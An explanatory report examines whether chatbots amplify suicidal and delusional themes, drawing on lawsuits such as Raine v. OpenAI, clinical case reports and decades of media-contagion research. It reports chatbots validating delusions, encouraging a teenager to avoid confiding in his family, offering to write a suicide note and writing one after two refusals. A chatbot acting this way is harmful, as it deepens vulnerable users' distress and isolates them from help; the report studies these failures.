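# Can chatbots amplify the harmful themes they are meant to contain?

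## What it means for a chatbot to amplify a theme

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. People use them to write letters and fix computer code, and many also talk to them about loneliness, grief, fears of being watched or thoughts of suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, *Technological folie à deux*, 2025), so that is about a million people a week.

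A theme is a subject that recurs in a conversation, such as suicide, persecution or a special mission. A chatbot amplifies a theme when the theme becomes more frequent, more intense, more strongly endorsed or more persistent than it would have been without the chatbot's contribution. The companies that build chatbots want them to keep harmful themes from growing. Dohnány and colleagues list media accounts in which such themes seemed to grow instead, with suicide, attempted homicide or delusional thinking following long chatbot use. Two of these researchers have seen similar patterns among patients in British clinics. Journalists call the delusional cases "AI psychosis", an informal label.

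*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) uses "harm amplification" in a different sense, to mean that a model makes a malicious user more capable, for instance by helping a novice write malicious software or by producing hundreds of fraudulent emails. Fear that grows during a conversation is a separate problem. The person does not set out to do harm and may learn nothing new, and the problem does not depend on the model making them more capable of harm.

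### What containing a theme asks of a chatbot

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have published guidance on what a chatbot should do when a user raises such a theme. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook for its models, and Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm give largely the same instructions. The chatbot should recognise the risk, respond with care, and point the user toward people who can help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted friend. It should also withhold anything that would make self-harm easier. The *Model Spec* calls for the same caution when the user only hints at danger.

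For delusions, which are firmly held false beliefs, the Model Spec asks the chatbot to affirm what the user feels without affirming or escalating the belief. OpenAI added this guidance in October 2025, when it extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further revisions of the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. In one example, a user writes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. In the approved reply, the chatbot acknowledges how strong the link seems, mentions that minds sometimes find patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what he was thinking. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the chatbot agrees that it all makes sense and asks which channels do it most.

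Both replies are friendly and stay on the subject. A chatbot can contain a theme while still discussing it, and the Model Spec requires it never to change the subject or quit when a conversation is about mental health. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that it can help to acknowledge and discuss the feelings behind suicidal thoughts. But a chatbot that keeps returning to suicide after the user has moved on is dwelling on it, and the line between discussing and dwelling is hard to draw. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

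### Four ways a theme can grow

Suppose a user planning a birthday picnic mentions that it might rain. The theme can come up more often, as when the chatbot works rain into its answers about sandwiches, chairs and games, and soon the user mentions it in every message. It can become more intense or more specific, so that a possible shower becomes a cloudburst that will flood the lower field at three o'clock. The chatbot can also endorse the theme more. The user suspects that it always rains on her birthday, and the chatbot first calls this a coincidence but later agrees that the weather follows her. Or the theme can persist, so that rain still comes up forty turns after the forecast has cleared and the conversation has moved to the guest list (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply).

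These four can vary independently. In OpenAI's example, the approved reply contains the word "newscasters" twice and the bad reply does not contain it at all, so a word count would rank the bad reply as better. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after he died by suicide as a teenager, and the same caution applies to the counts of suicide mentions in their lawsuit, because a reply that offers a crisis line also adds to the count.

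Researchers' measures differ in the kind of growth they can detect. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) labels each message by whether it endorses a delusion. This captures how often endorsement occurs and how long it continues, but mild and extreme endorsements get the same label. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and treats it as the intensity of delusion-related language. The score is a computed probability that the message belongs with posts from online forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 means that the text more clearly resembles such a post. The belief it expresses may also be stronger, but the score alone does not establish that.

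### Where the change happens

A theme can grow in the chatbot's text, in the user's text, or in the user's mind and behaviour. A transcript gives direct evidence of only the first two. A user may write less about suicide because the thoughts have eased or because she has decided to hide them, and a novelist may write about it more without feeling any different. Mehta and colleagues state that their labels describe the content of messages, not belief, conviction, distress or clinical state. To learn about those, someone has to interview the person, give her a questionnaire or find out what she did afterwards.

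Anthropic analysed emotional conversations with Claude and found that users who came for coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice typically expressed more positive feelings as the conversation went on. The company took this as a sign that Claude does not amplify negative patterns. The finding is reassuring, and it is based on the users' own words. But it is an average, so a small number of conversations could go the other way without changing it much. Positive feeling is also a poor measure of some of the themes that worry clinicians. Someone who is becoming convinced that he has a mission to save the world may sound happier with every message. Of the 185 reports collected in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 60 involved grandiose beliefs and 40 involved persecutory ones.

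### Why a conversation can drift

During a conversation, the text a chatbot's model works from changes, but the model itself stays the same. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own earlier replies, and the model processes all of it again before producing the next reply. If the conversation grows too long, ChatGPT drops part of it, prioritising the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts are left.

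Whatever the user has written shapes the chatbot's next reply, which can lead to mirroring, where the chatbot takes up the user's words, tone or beliefs. The chatbot's earlier replies also shape the next one, an effect this report calls chatbot self-influence. Anthropic explains in a December 2025 account of its safeguards that a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. Dohnány and colleagues combine these effects into a loop. The user voices a belief, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the stronger version becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next reply.

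Training can strengthen the loop. As part of training, raters score sample replies, and developers adjust the model to make the kind of reply that raters prefer more likely. People tend to prefer information that fits what they already believe. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a model can therefore learn to validate users because validation feels good to raters, whether or not it is accurate or helps the user in the long run. This tendency is called sycophancy. Training can also counteract it. Anthropic rewards its models for appropriate replies to people in crisis, and OpenAI had clinicians write ideal answers. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly a particular model leans toward agreement.

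A safety test that consists of one message cannot catch drift. It can expose a reply that is bad on its own, but a reply that goes only slightly further than the previous one looks harmless if the test leaves out the earlier exchange. Anthropic's own figures from late 2025 suggest how much this matters. Given single messages that carried a clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 did so 97.2% of the time. In test conversations of several turns, the scores were 86% and 56%, so two models that were almost identical on single messages were 30 points apart. The longer test also examined other things, such as whether the chatbot asked clarifying questions, so length may not explain the whole drop.

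Staging long conversations with people in crisis is neither practical nor safe, so many researchers use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person, such as someone with depression who wants reassurance. An LLM judge, also a language model, scores the messages against a written rubric. A simulated user has no mind that could change, so these studies measure only the text of the conversations. The judges' scores are rough, but so are clinicians' scores. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41, and a clinician's and the judge's ratings correlated at 0.49.

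### The rival explanation

If a chatbot feeds a theme, the theme will probably grow on both sides of the transcript, but the same will happen if the user was getting worse anyway and the chatbot only reflected it. Mehta and colleagues describe this second possibility, in which the delusion would have run much the same course whatever the chatbot produced. Radio and television offer a precedent, since they have supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

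Illness may also come before heavy use. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* raises the possibility that people with emerging psychosis seek out a chatbot's company, which would make the long conversations an early sign of the illness. Another clinical article, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, treats it as equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. In that case, the chatbot's contribution would count as amplification even though the illness came first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is similarly careful, saying that chatbot use "may interact with" existing vulnerabilities. For the published cases, it is hard even to guess how the person would have fared otherwise, since, as *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out, most of these people's diagnoses are unknown.

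The rival explanation is harder to dismiss because chatbots have so many users. Distress exists in every society, as OpenAI notes, so some will appear in any product with hundreds of millions of users. Among a million people who write about suicidal plans in one week, some will get worse the next with or without a chatbot. Others will get better, since people often look for help when they are at their lowest.

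Comparing the end of a conversation with its beginning cannot show whether the chatbot amplified a theme, because nobody observes what the user would have said without the chatbot. Suppose a user brings up a fear in four of her first ten messages and six of her last ten. If she would have brought it up in eight of the last ten without the chatbot, the chatbot held the fear back, even though it grew. If she would have brought it up in only two, the chatbot amplified it.

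Whether the chatbot amplified a theme also depends on what we compare it with. Without it, she might have talked to a friend, written in a diary, used a more sceptical chatbot or lain awake alone. Even a reply that plainly encourages a delusion does not prove that the user ended up more deluded than she would have after a different reply. Mehta and colleagues point out that the obvious alternative, contradicting the delusion, often fails.

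Some comparisons don't show whether a chatbot amplified a theme. Shimgekar and colleagues compare simulated users modelled on people who had posted about delusion-like experiences with simulated users modelled on people who had not. Both groups talk to a chatbot, so a steeper rise in the first group may indicate who is more at risk, but not what that group would have written without a chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues come closer. They take a simulated conversation up to the first seriously concerning reply, replace that reply with a safer one, and let both versions continue. Since the two versions are identical before that reply, a consistent difference afterwards, over hundreds of such pairs, comes from the reply. However, they score the chatbot's later text, and a language model plays the user.

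The most convincing method with real people is to assign them at random to different chatbots, or to none, so that those who would have got worse anyway are spread evenly across the groups. Mehta and colleagues rule this out as unethical for severe delusions, because it would mean trying to cause the episodes under study. They use timing instead, testing whether the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. This is better evidence of amplification than a theme growing in both the user's and the chatbot's messages. But something outside the transcript could still explain the result. For example, several sleepless nights could change what the user types and lead the chatbot to reply in kind, while the lack of sleep keeps making the user worse.

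## Court records and case reports

Some of the most detailed public records of a harmful theme growing in a chatbot conversation come from lawsuits. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, thought ChatGPT was a study tool until they found the conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI in August 2025.

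In *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), Adam Raine's parents describe a gradual change in what he discussed with ChatGPT. At first he asked about geometry, chemistry and university admissions. In late autumn he wrote about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after his dog and his grandmother died. He first brought up suicide in December. By March, according to his parents, he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT and had told it about several suicide attempts.

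### The family's counts and OpenAI's answer

The Raines' lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. They also cite OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates the likelihood that a message contains material such as self-harm or violence. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and the weekly number rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. Matthew Raine (2025) repeated the 1,275 mentions and the sixfold ratio in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. Arshad (2025) reported the counts in the Fortune article *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. Both sources rely on figures from the family's side, so neither independently confirms them.

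In December 2025 the Washington Post published its own analysis. Mukesh (2025) reports in *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* that the family's lawyers supplied data from Adam's account for it. The Post counted 74 suicide warnings from ChatGPT and 243 mentions of one suicide method, more than three for every warning.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history shows it did not cause his death. It also says he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, writes that OpenAI also argues Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. A lawyer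 for the family called this attempt to shift liability disingenuous and pointed out that ChatGPT had offered to write a suicide note.

The two sides disagree less about some of the facts than their conclusions suggest. In their complaint, the parents quote Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources, but allege that it then carried on helping him. Neither fact rules out amplification. Thoughts that began at 11 can become more frequent or intense at 16, and a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and reinforce the harmful theme in the next.

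Matthew Raine told the Senate that ChatGPT radically changed his son Adam's thinking within months. But he also testified that the family had no idea Adam was suicidal, so they could not have observed how his thoughts developed before the autumn. Other parts of Adam's life were changing too. A New York Times report, copied in the AI Incident Database, describes a flare-up of a long-standing bowel illness that led him to switch to online schooling, after which he often stayed up at night and slept late. It also describes improving grades and regular trips to the gym with his brother. This mixture makes it hard to predict how he would have fared without ChatGPT.

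No court is close to ruling on these arguments. In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits under one court, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order also paused all 12 cases until a new judge, Ethan Schulman, took over. In August, he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules of product liability. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October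 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### Testing the sixfold ratio

ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, but part of that gap may reflect how much more ChatGPT wrote. Tuquero quotes a 32-word message in which Adam called ChatGPT his only friend, and reports that the reply was 384 words, twelve times as long. If all their exchanges had been like that, ChatGPT would have mentioned suicide about half as often per word as Adam did. One exchange is a poor guide to seven months of conversation, but a ratio adjusted for length could look very different.

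Referrals to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline also add to ChatGPT's count, but they probably explain only a small part of the gap. If ChatGPT had directed Adam to help 100 times and used the word "suicide" three times on each occasion, removing those 300 mentions would still leave 975, more than four and a half times Adam's total. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 and the Post's 74 may measure different things, because OpenAI includes suggestions to contact trusted people.

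The totals also depend on what the Raines' lawyers counted as a mention, which the paragraph giving the totals does not define. *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* quotes five messages in which Adam announced that he was about to end his life or described preparing for it, and only one contains the word "suicide". If the lawyers counted only that word, they missed much of what he wrote on the subject. ChatGPT, by contrast, tends to use the standard term. When Adam asked whether it would consider him suicidal, it answered with a short definition of suicidal ideation, which added to its total without encouraging anything.

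Some of the most troubling replies would not have been counted. After Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT replied that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. Another time, it told him that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything. Neither passage, as quoted, mentions suicide, but both could make him less likely to turn to his family, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's *Model Spec* prescribes.

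The flagged messages are more informative in that they show a change over time. But Adam was also using ChatGPT for more and more things. If he sent ten times as many messages in April as in December, a tenfold rise in flags would leave the share of flagged messages unchanged. The flags are also uncertain, since only 181 of the 377 scored above 50% and only 23 above 90%. The last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk, so the software evidently missed some of the most important evidence.

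Outsiders cannot redo these counts without the full conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. The Post reported later that month that the full conversations were still not public. Until independent researchers can read them, the quoted replies are better evidence of amplification than the ratio, because readers can at least judge what each reply encourages.

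### Cases that follow other patterns

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents decided not to sue, but her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR her ChatGPT log of nearly 1,800 pages. NPR could therefore read far more than the passages that lawyers select for a complaint. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the log as mostly recipes, job applications and other everyday requests. But Rottenberg had also used a popular prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry.

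When she told "Harry" about her suicidal thoughts, the reply praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help, a safety plan and the crisis line. On its own, that reply follows much of the companies' guidance. Later she asked ChatGPT to write her suicide note. It refused twice, then wrote the note the third time. A test that stopped after the first or second request would have recorded a success. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

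NPR also showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention organisation. She found that ChatGPT answered Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind. It did not explore why she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her human therapist. The danger here was less that ChatGPT repeated the theme than that it gave Rottenberg a private place to continue it. Counting how often the word "suicide" appears would do little to detect this danger.

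Tuquero reports that Zane Shamblin, a Texas college student, first used ChatGPT for homework and casual conversation about things like recipes, according to his family. The exchanges became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine also used, in May 2024. Eventually he and the chatbot were telling each other "I love you." He died by suicide in July 2025, aged 23. The family's account suggests that ChatGPT mirrored his affection, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot amplified suicidal themes. Judging that would require seeing how ChatGPT replied when he wrote about suicide.

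404 Media reports two replies that ChatGPT gave Austin Gordon, whose death led to another lawsuit. On Valentine's Day 2024, he told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see how it would answer, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025, its reply to the same declaration was "I love you too." His declaration had hardly changed, so something on the chatbot's side must explain the difference. It could be the new model, which users and OpenAI itself came to regard as overly sycophantic, or earlier conversations, if ChatGPT was drawing on them when it replied.

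Mathias Habib's family goes further, alleging that ChatGPT introduced the theme. Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the full logs confirm this, it would be much harder to argue that the chatbot only reflected what he brought to it. However, The San Francisco Focal reports that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. His father points out that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is the usual Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" is a common translation, so even a harmless conversation about ancient ethics could repeat them often.

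### What clinicians have recorded

Clinicians can add a diagnosis and a record of what happened after treatment, which most court filings lack. In *"You're Not Crazy"*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. They read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had validated and encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. The delusions went away in hospital, with antipsychotic medication.

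They returned three months later. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and continued her long chatbot sessions. Stimulants can contribute to psychosis, and she had also been short of sleep before the first episode. The logs are good evidence that the chatbot endorsed the delusion. But because several likely causes were present at once, her doctors could not tell how much the endorsement contributed, or whether she would have become ill without it.

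In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a whole psychiatric service, covering nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region, for notes that mentioned chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem. The cases came from clinical notes rather than lawsuits or newspapers, so the study shows that clinicians see such cases in ordinary practice.

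One psychiatric patient in 1,400 is an unreliable estimate of how many suffer this kind of harm. Clinicians write about a chatbot only if they learn of it and think it relevant, which would make the true number higher. But a note that a patient used a chatbot while getting worse does not prove that the chatbot was responsible. Clinical notes also rarely include the conversation, so they usually cannot show whether the chatbot endorsed the theme, resisted it or had no effect on it.

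### From single cases to causes and rates

One authentic log is enough to establish that a chatbot is capable of a behavior. The Rottenberg log shows that ChatGPT could give sound advice about suicidal thoughts and later write a suicide note that it had twice refused to write. This is true whatever caused her death, and researchers can test for this specific failure.

The effect on the person is harder to establish, because the log doesn't show what they would have done without the chatbot. Reiley told NPR that without ChatGPT her daughter would probably have let more of her distress show to friends, family or her therapist, and might still be alive. But she told the broadcaster WKBW that "we won't and can't know" whether her daughter would have been more inclined to confide in a person.

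The cases also don't show how often chatbots amplify a theme. In his Senate testimony, Raine cites an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT about suicide before dying by suicide. This is a rough guess, but if it is even close, the 33 coordinated suits, some of which do not involve a death, cover a tiny fraction of such conversations. Lawyers and journalists learn mainly of conversations that alarmed a family, and people who felt better after talking to a chatbot have no reason to sue. Even the 19 users who donated their chat logs to researchers had reported psychological harm beforehand.

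## Studies of media coverage and later suicides

Researchers who study news coverage of suicide can reasonably estimate how many people in a whole population would have died by suicide in a given month without a particular story, and they compare that estimate with the number who did. They cannot know how a single reader would have fared without the coverage.

Researchers call a rise in suicides after certain kinds of coverage the Werther effect. The name comes from Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero dies by suicide and, according to rumour, inspired imitators across Europe. The Papageno effect is the protective effect of stories about people who coped with a suicidal crisis. Papageno, a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, is close to ending his life when three boys remind him of other ways to deal with his troubles.

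### Estimating what would have happened anyway

In *The influence of suggestion on suicide* (1974), the American sociologist David Phillips looked at suicides reported on the front page of the New York Times between 1947 and 1967. For each one, he found the number of suicides in the United States that month, or the following month if the story ran after the 23rd. He estimated the expected number by averaging the totals for the same month one year earlier and one year later.

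In November 1965, for example, the front page reported the death of Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader, and 1,710 Americans died by suicide that month. The expected number was 1,652, the average of the totals for November 1964 (1,639) and November 1966 (1,665), so the excess was 58. Comparing the same month in different years removes the effect of the season, and averaging the years before and after removes any steady trend.

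An excess of 58 suicides in one month is weak evidence, because totals of this size can easily differ by that much by chance. But suicides rose after 26 of the 33 stories. If the stories had no effect, suicides would rise after 26 or more of them less than once in a thousand tries.

Phillips also tested other explanations. Suicides were not high in the month before a story, as they should have been if a wave had already been building. Stories on the front pages of both the Times and the New York Daily News were followed by an average of 51 excess deaths, compared with 22 for stories on the front page of the Times alone. British suicides did not rise after stories that made the front page in New York but not the front page of Britain's Daily Mirror. Grief also seemed an unlikely cause, since suicides rose after the deaths of five American presidents and fell after the deaths of three.

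Monthly totals are crude because they include deaths that came before the story. Bollen and Phillips, in *Imitative Suicides*, used daily figures and found that American suicides increased only after television news stories, and that the effect probably lasted no more than 10 days. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) counted 1,666 teenage suicides within seven days of 38 broadcast stories, 7% more than the expected 1,555. The difference remained after corrections for the day of the week, the month, holidays and yearly trends.

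Researchers can also fit a statistical model to earlier years and use it to forecast the number of suicides after a death. A Columbia University team did this for the months after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014 and counted 18,690 suicides, 1,841 more than its model predicted, according to Vice's *Suicides Increased in the Months After Robin Williams's Death*. The lead author, David Fink, acknowledged that something else could have caused the increase. A forecast accounts for season and trend, but it cannot rule out the effect of another event in the same months.

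### Pooled results and null results

In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) carried out a meta-analysis of earlier studies. They found 31 suitable studies and based their main results on the 20 with a lower risk of bias. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (14 studies, 95% confidence interval 8 to 18%). When reports gave the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (11 studies, 18 to 44%). Most of these studies followed the population for about a month or less.

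For suicide coverage in general, they found no clear effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, with a confidence interval from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise. This per-article figure isn't directly comparable to the 13%, which comes from comparing periods with and without coverage of a celebrity's death. If each article added 0.2%, fifty articles would add about 10%. But the estimate comes from only five studies, which typically looked just one day ahead and mixed harmful articles with harmless and possibly helpful ones.

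The 13% increase also averages very different results. The increase was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) cites research in which only three of 11 celebrity suicides in South Korea, and two of six in France, had a detectable effect.

Domaradzki reviewed 108 papers, of which 69 found that media coverage had a harmful effect, 16 found no effect, nine had mixed results and four found a protective effect. Support for the Werther effect is weaker when individual findings are counted instead of papers. The sociologist Steven Stack counted 419 findings, and only 36% showed imitation. The gap may be partly because a paper can test several age groups and time periods and report an effect in just one.

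Some of the null results come from researchers who rechecked the best-known studies. Wasserman reexamined the front-page stories that Phillips had used and found an increase in suicides only after stories about celebrity suicides. *Network television news stories about suicide* covers every such story on the American networks from 1973 to 1984 and reports no reliable association with suicides among adults. It also notes that the more comprehensive earlier studies tended to find smaller effects, as one would expect if some of the first results were partly due to chance.

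Studies that find no effect may also go unpublished. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, warn that researchers may be keen to report an effect and keep quiet when they find none. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues saw signs of this in the celebrity studies, where results close to zero seemed to be missing. If those results are missing, the 13% estimate is too high. They did not see this pattern in the studies of deaths by the same method.

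Their other checks changed the celebrity estimate only a little. It fell to 10% both when they added studies with a serious risk of bias and when they kept only one of the three studies about Robin Williams. The result does not depend on a few studies, but reanalysis cannot fully make up for unpublished results. A newer meta-analysis, Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues' *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (2026), examines whether reporting guidelines improve coverage and reduce suicides.

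### The amount of coverage and its content

Suicides generally increase more after stories that get more publicity. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* found a larger increase when more networks carried a story, and Phillips had found the same pattern for newspapers. But in Australia, the death of the singer Kurt Cobain received wide and cautious coverage, and suicides did not increase. Domaradzki attributes this to the cautious style, although many celebrity deaths have no detectable effect on suicides.

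Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, examined both the amount and the content of coverage. They coded 497 articles about suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers during six months of 2005. For each article, they compared the local suicide rate in the week after publication with the rate two weeks earlier. They skipped the week before publication in case television or the internet had already reported the story.

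Repeated reports of the same suicide were associated with increases in suicides, while front-page placement made no clear difference. Articles about people who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them were associated with decreases, and this result led the researchers to name the Papageno effect. The correlations were weak, at 0.12 for repetition and −0.15 for articles about suicidal thoughts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Only 26 articles were about suicidal thoughts without suicidal acts.

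Articles that gave contact details for a support service were also associated with increases in suicides. The contact details themselves seem unlikely to have caused these increases. In these newspapers, expert advice and contact details often appeared alongside sensational material, such as claims that the social problems behind suicide were getting worse. Attributing a text's effect to a single element can therefore be misleading.

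In *Is the narrative the message?*, Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) examined the overall story told by each of 6,367 articles published in the Toronto media market between 2011 and 2014. They classed an article as a "Werther" narrative if it described a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide along with the method. A "Papageno" narrative had to contain something protective, such as an alternative to suicide or a message of hope, and no suicide or attempt. Over the four weeks after publication, suicides rose or levelled off following the 2,882 Werther articles and declined following the 355 Papageno articles. Suicides changed little after the remaining articles.

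This fits the Austrian result, but it is weaker evidence than the number of articles suggests. The researchers had to reconstruct the narratives from an earlier study's coding, and they treated articles from the same week as independent events. An average week had about 14 Werther articles and one or two Papageno articles, so many of the same deaths followed both kinds. The number of Papageno articles also more than doubled between 2011 and 2014, so any other change in Toronto over those years could affect the comparison.

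The Austrian and Canadian studies compare articles with deaths across a whole region, so they cannot show that the people who died had read the articles. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group figures is known as the ecological fallacy. The usual reply is that the pattern is hard to explain otherwise, since increases tend to come after the coverage, in the places that received it, and especially in deaths by the reported method. Interviews provide limited evidence about individuals. In Taiwanese research that Domaradzki cites, 87% of people who had survived an attempt by one heavily publicised method said the media had influenced their choice of method. This does not show whether they would have attempted suicide anyway.

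Outcomes other than death can be ambiguous. *Are Celebrity Suicides 'Contagious' Among Regular Folk?* (Thompson, 2024) reports on a model that uses a surge in crisis-line calls after Robin Williams's death as a sign of spreading suicidal thoughts, but a call is also a request for help. In a 1996 American study listed by Sisask and Värnik, crisis calls rose after a celebrity's suicide without the expected increase in deaths. Mentions of suicide in a chatbot log can likewise be a sign of spreading suicidal thoughts, a request for help, or both.

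### Trials of coping stories

Randomised trials avoid the ecological problem because the researchers know who read what. Exposing people to coverage that might lead to suicide would be unethical, so these trials test coping stories, and they measure thoughts and attitudes rather than deaths.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) obtained the original data from eight trials with 2,350 participants in Austria and Australia for *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*. In one trial, some people read a newspaper article about a man who got through a suicidal crisis with help from a crisis line, while the others read an article by the same journalist about residents annoyed by an infrastructure project. In another trial, men watched a three-hour documentary series about either coping with crises or how the brain works.

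The main analysis covered 569 people in six trials who were more vulnerable to suicide, for example because they scored above the median for suicidal thoughts at the start. The coping stories reduced their suicidal thoughts by 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of people who received a coping story would have a lower score than the control group's average, compared with 50% if the stories did nothing. Among all participants in the same trials, the reduction was only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

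The benefit is small, and nobody knows how long it lasts. Half of the trials took their final measurement immediately after the story, and none took it more than four weeks later. Several measured beliefs about surviving and coping, which are related to suicidal thoughts but not the same. The researchers decided to focus the main analysis on vulnerable people after registering a different plan. Even so, the trials assigned people at random, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than any of the population studies. They suggest that a text can discuss suicidal thoughts and leave vulnerable readers slightly better off.

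Researchers have since studied other audiences and formats. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* is a trial with people in psychiatric care, whom earlier trials had not specifically studied. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) tests social media posts, which are much shorter than the articles and films in previous experiments.

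### Why a story might affect a reader

Suicides may rise after media coverage because readers identify with the person who died. They may share that person's age, sex or nationality, or look up to someone famous. The larger increases after entertainers' deaths fit this explanation, as does research from Japan, where suicides rose after coverage of Japanese victims but not foreign ones. Niederkrotenthaler writes in an overview that vulnerable people who identify with a suicidal character seem to be the most affected, and that their suicidal thoughts can increase or decrease depending on the content.

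People also learn by watching others, so a reader may learn from a story that suicide is a way to respond to a crisis. Heavy coverage could make suicide seem normal or acceptable even to readers who do not identify with anyone in the stories. A report that names a method can make that method come to mind more easily. The 30% rise in deaths by the reported method supports this last explanation, but total suicides also rose, so people were not simply switching methods.

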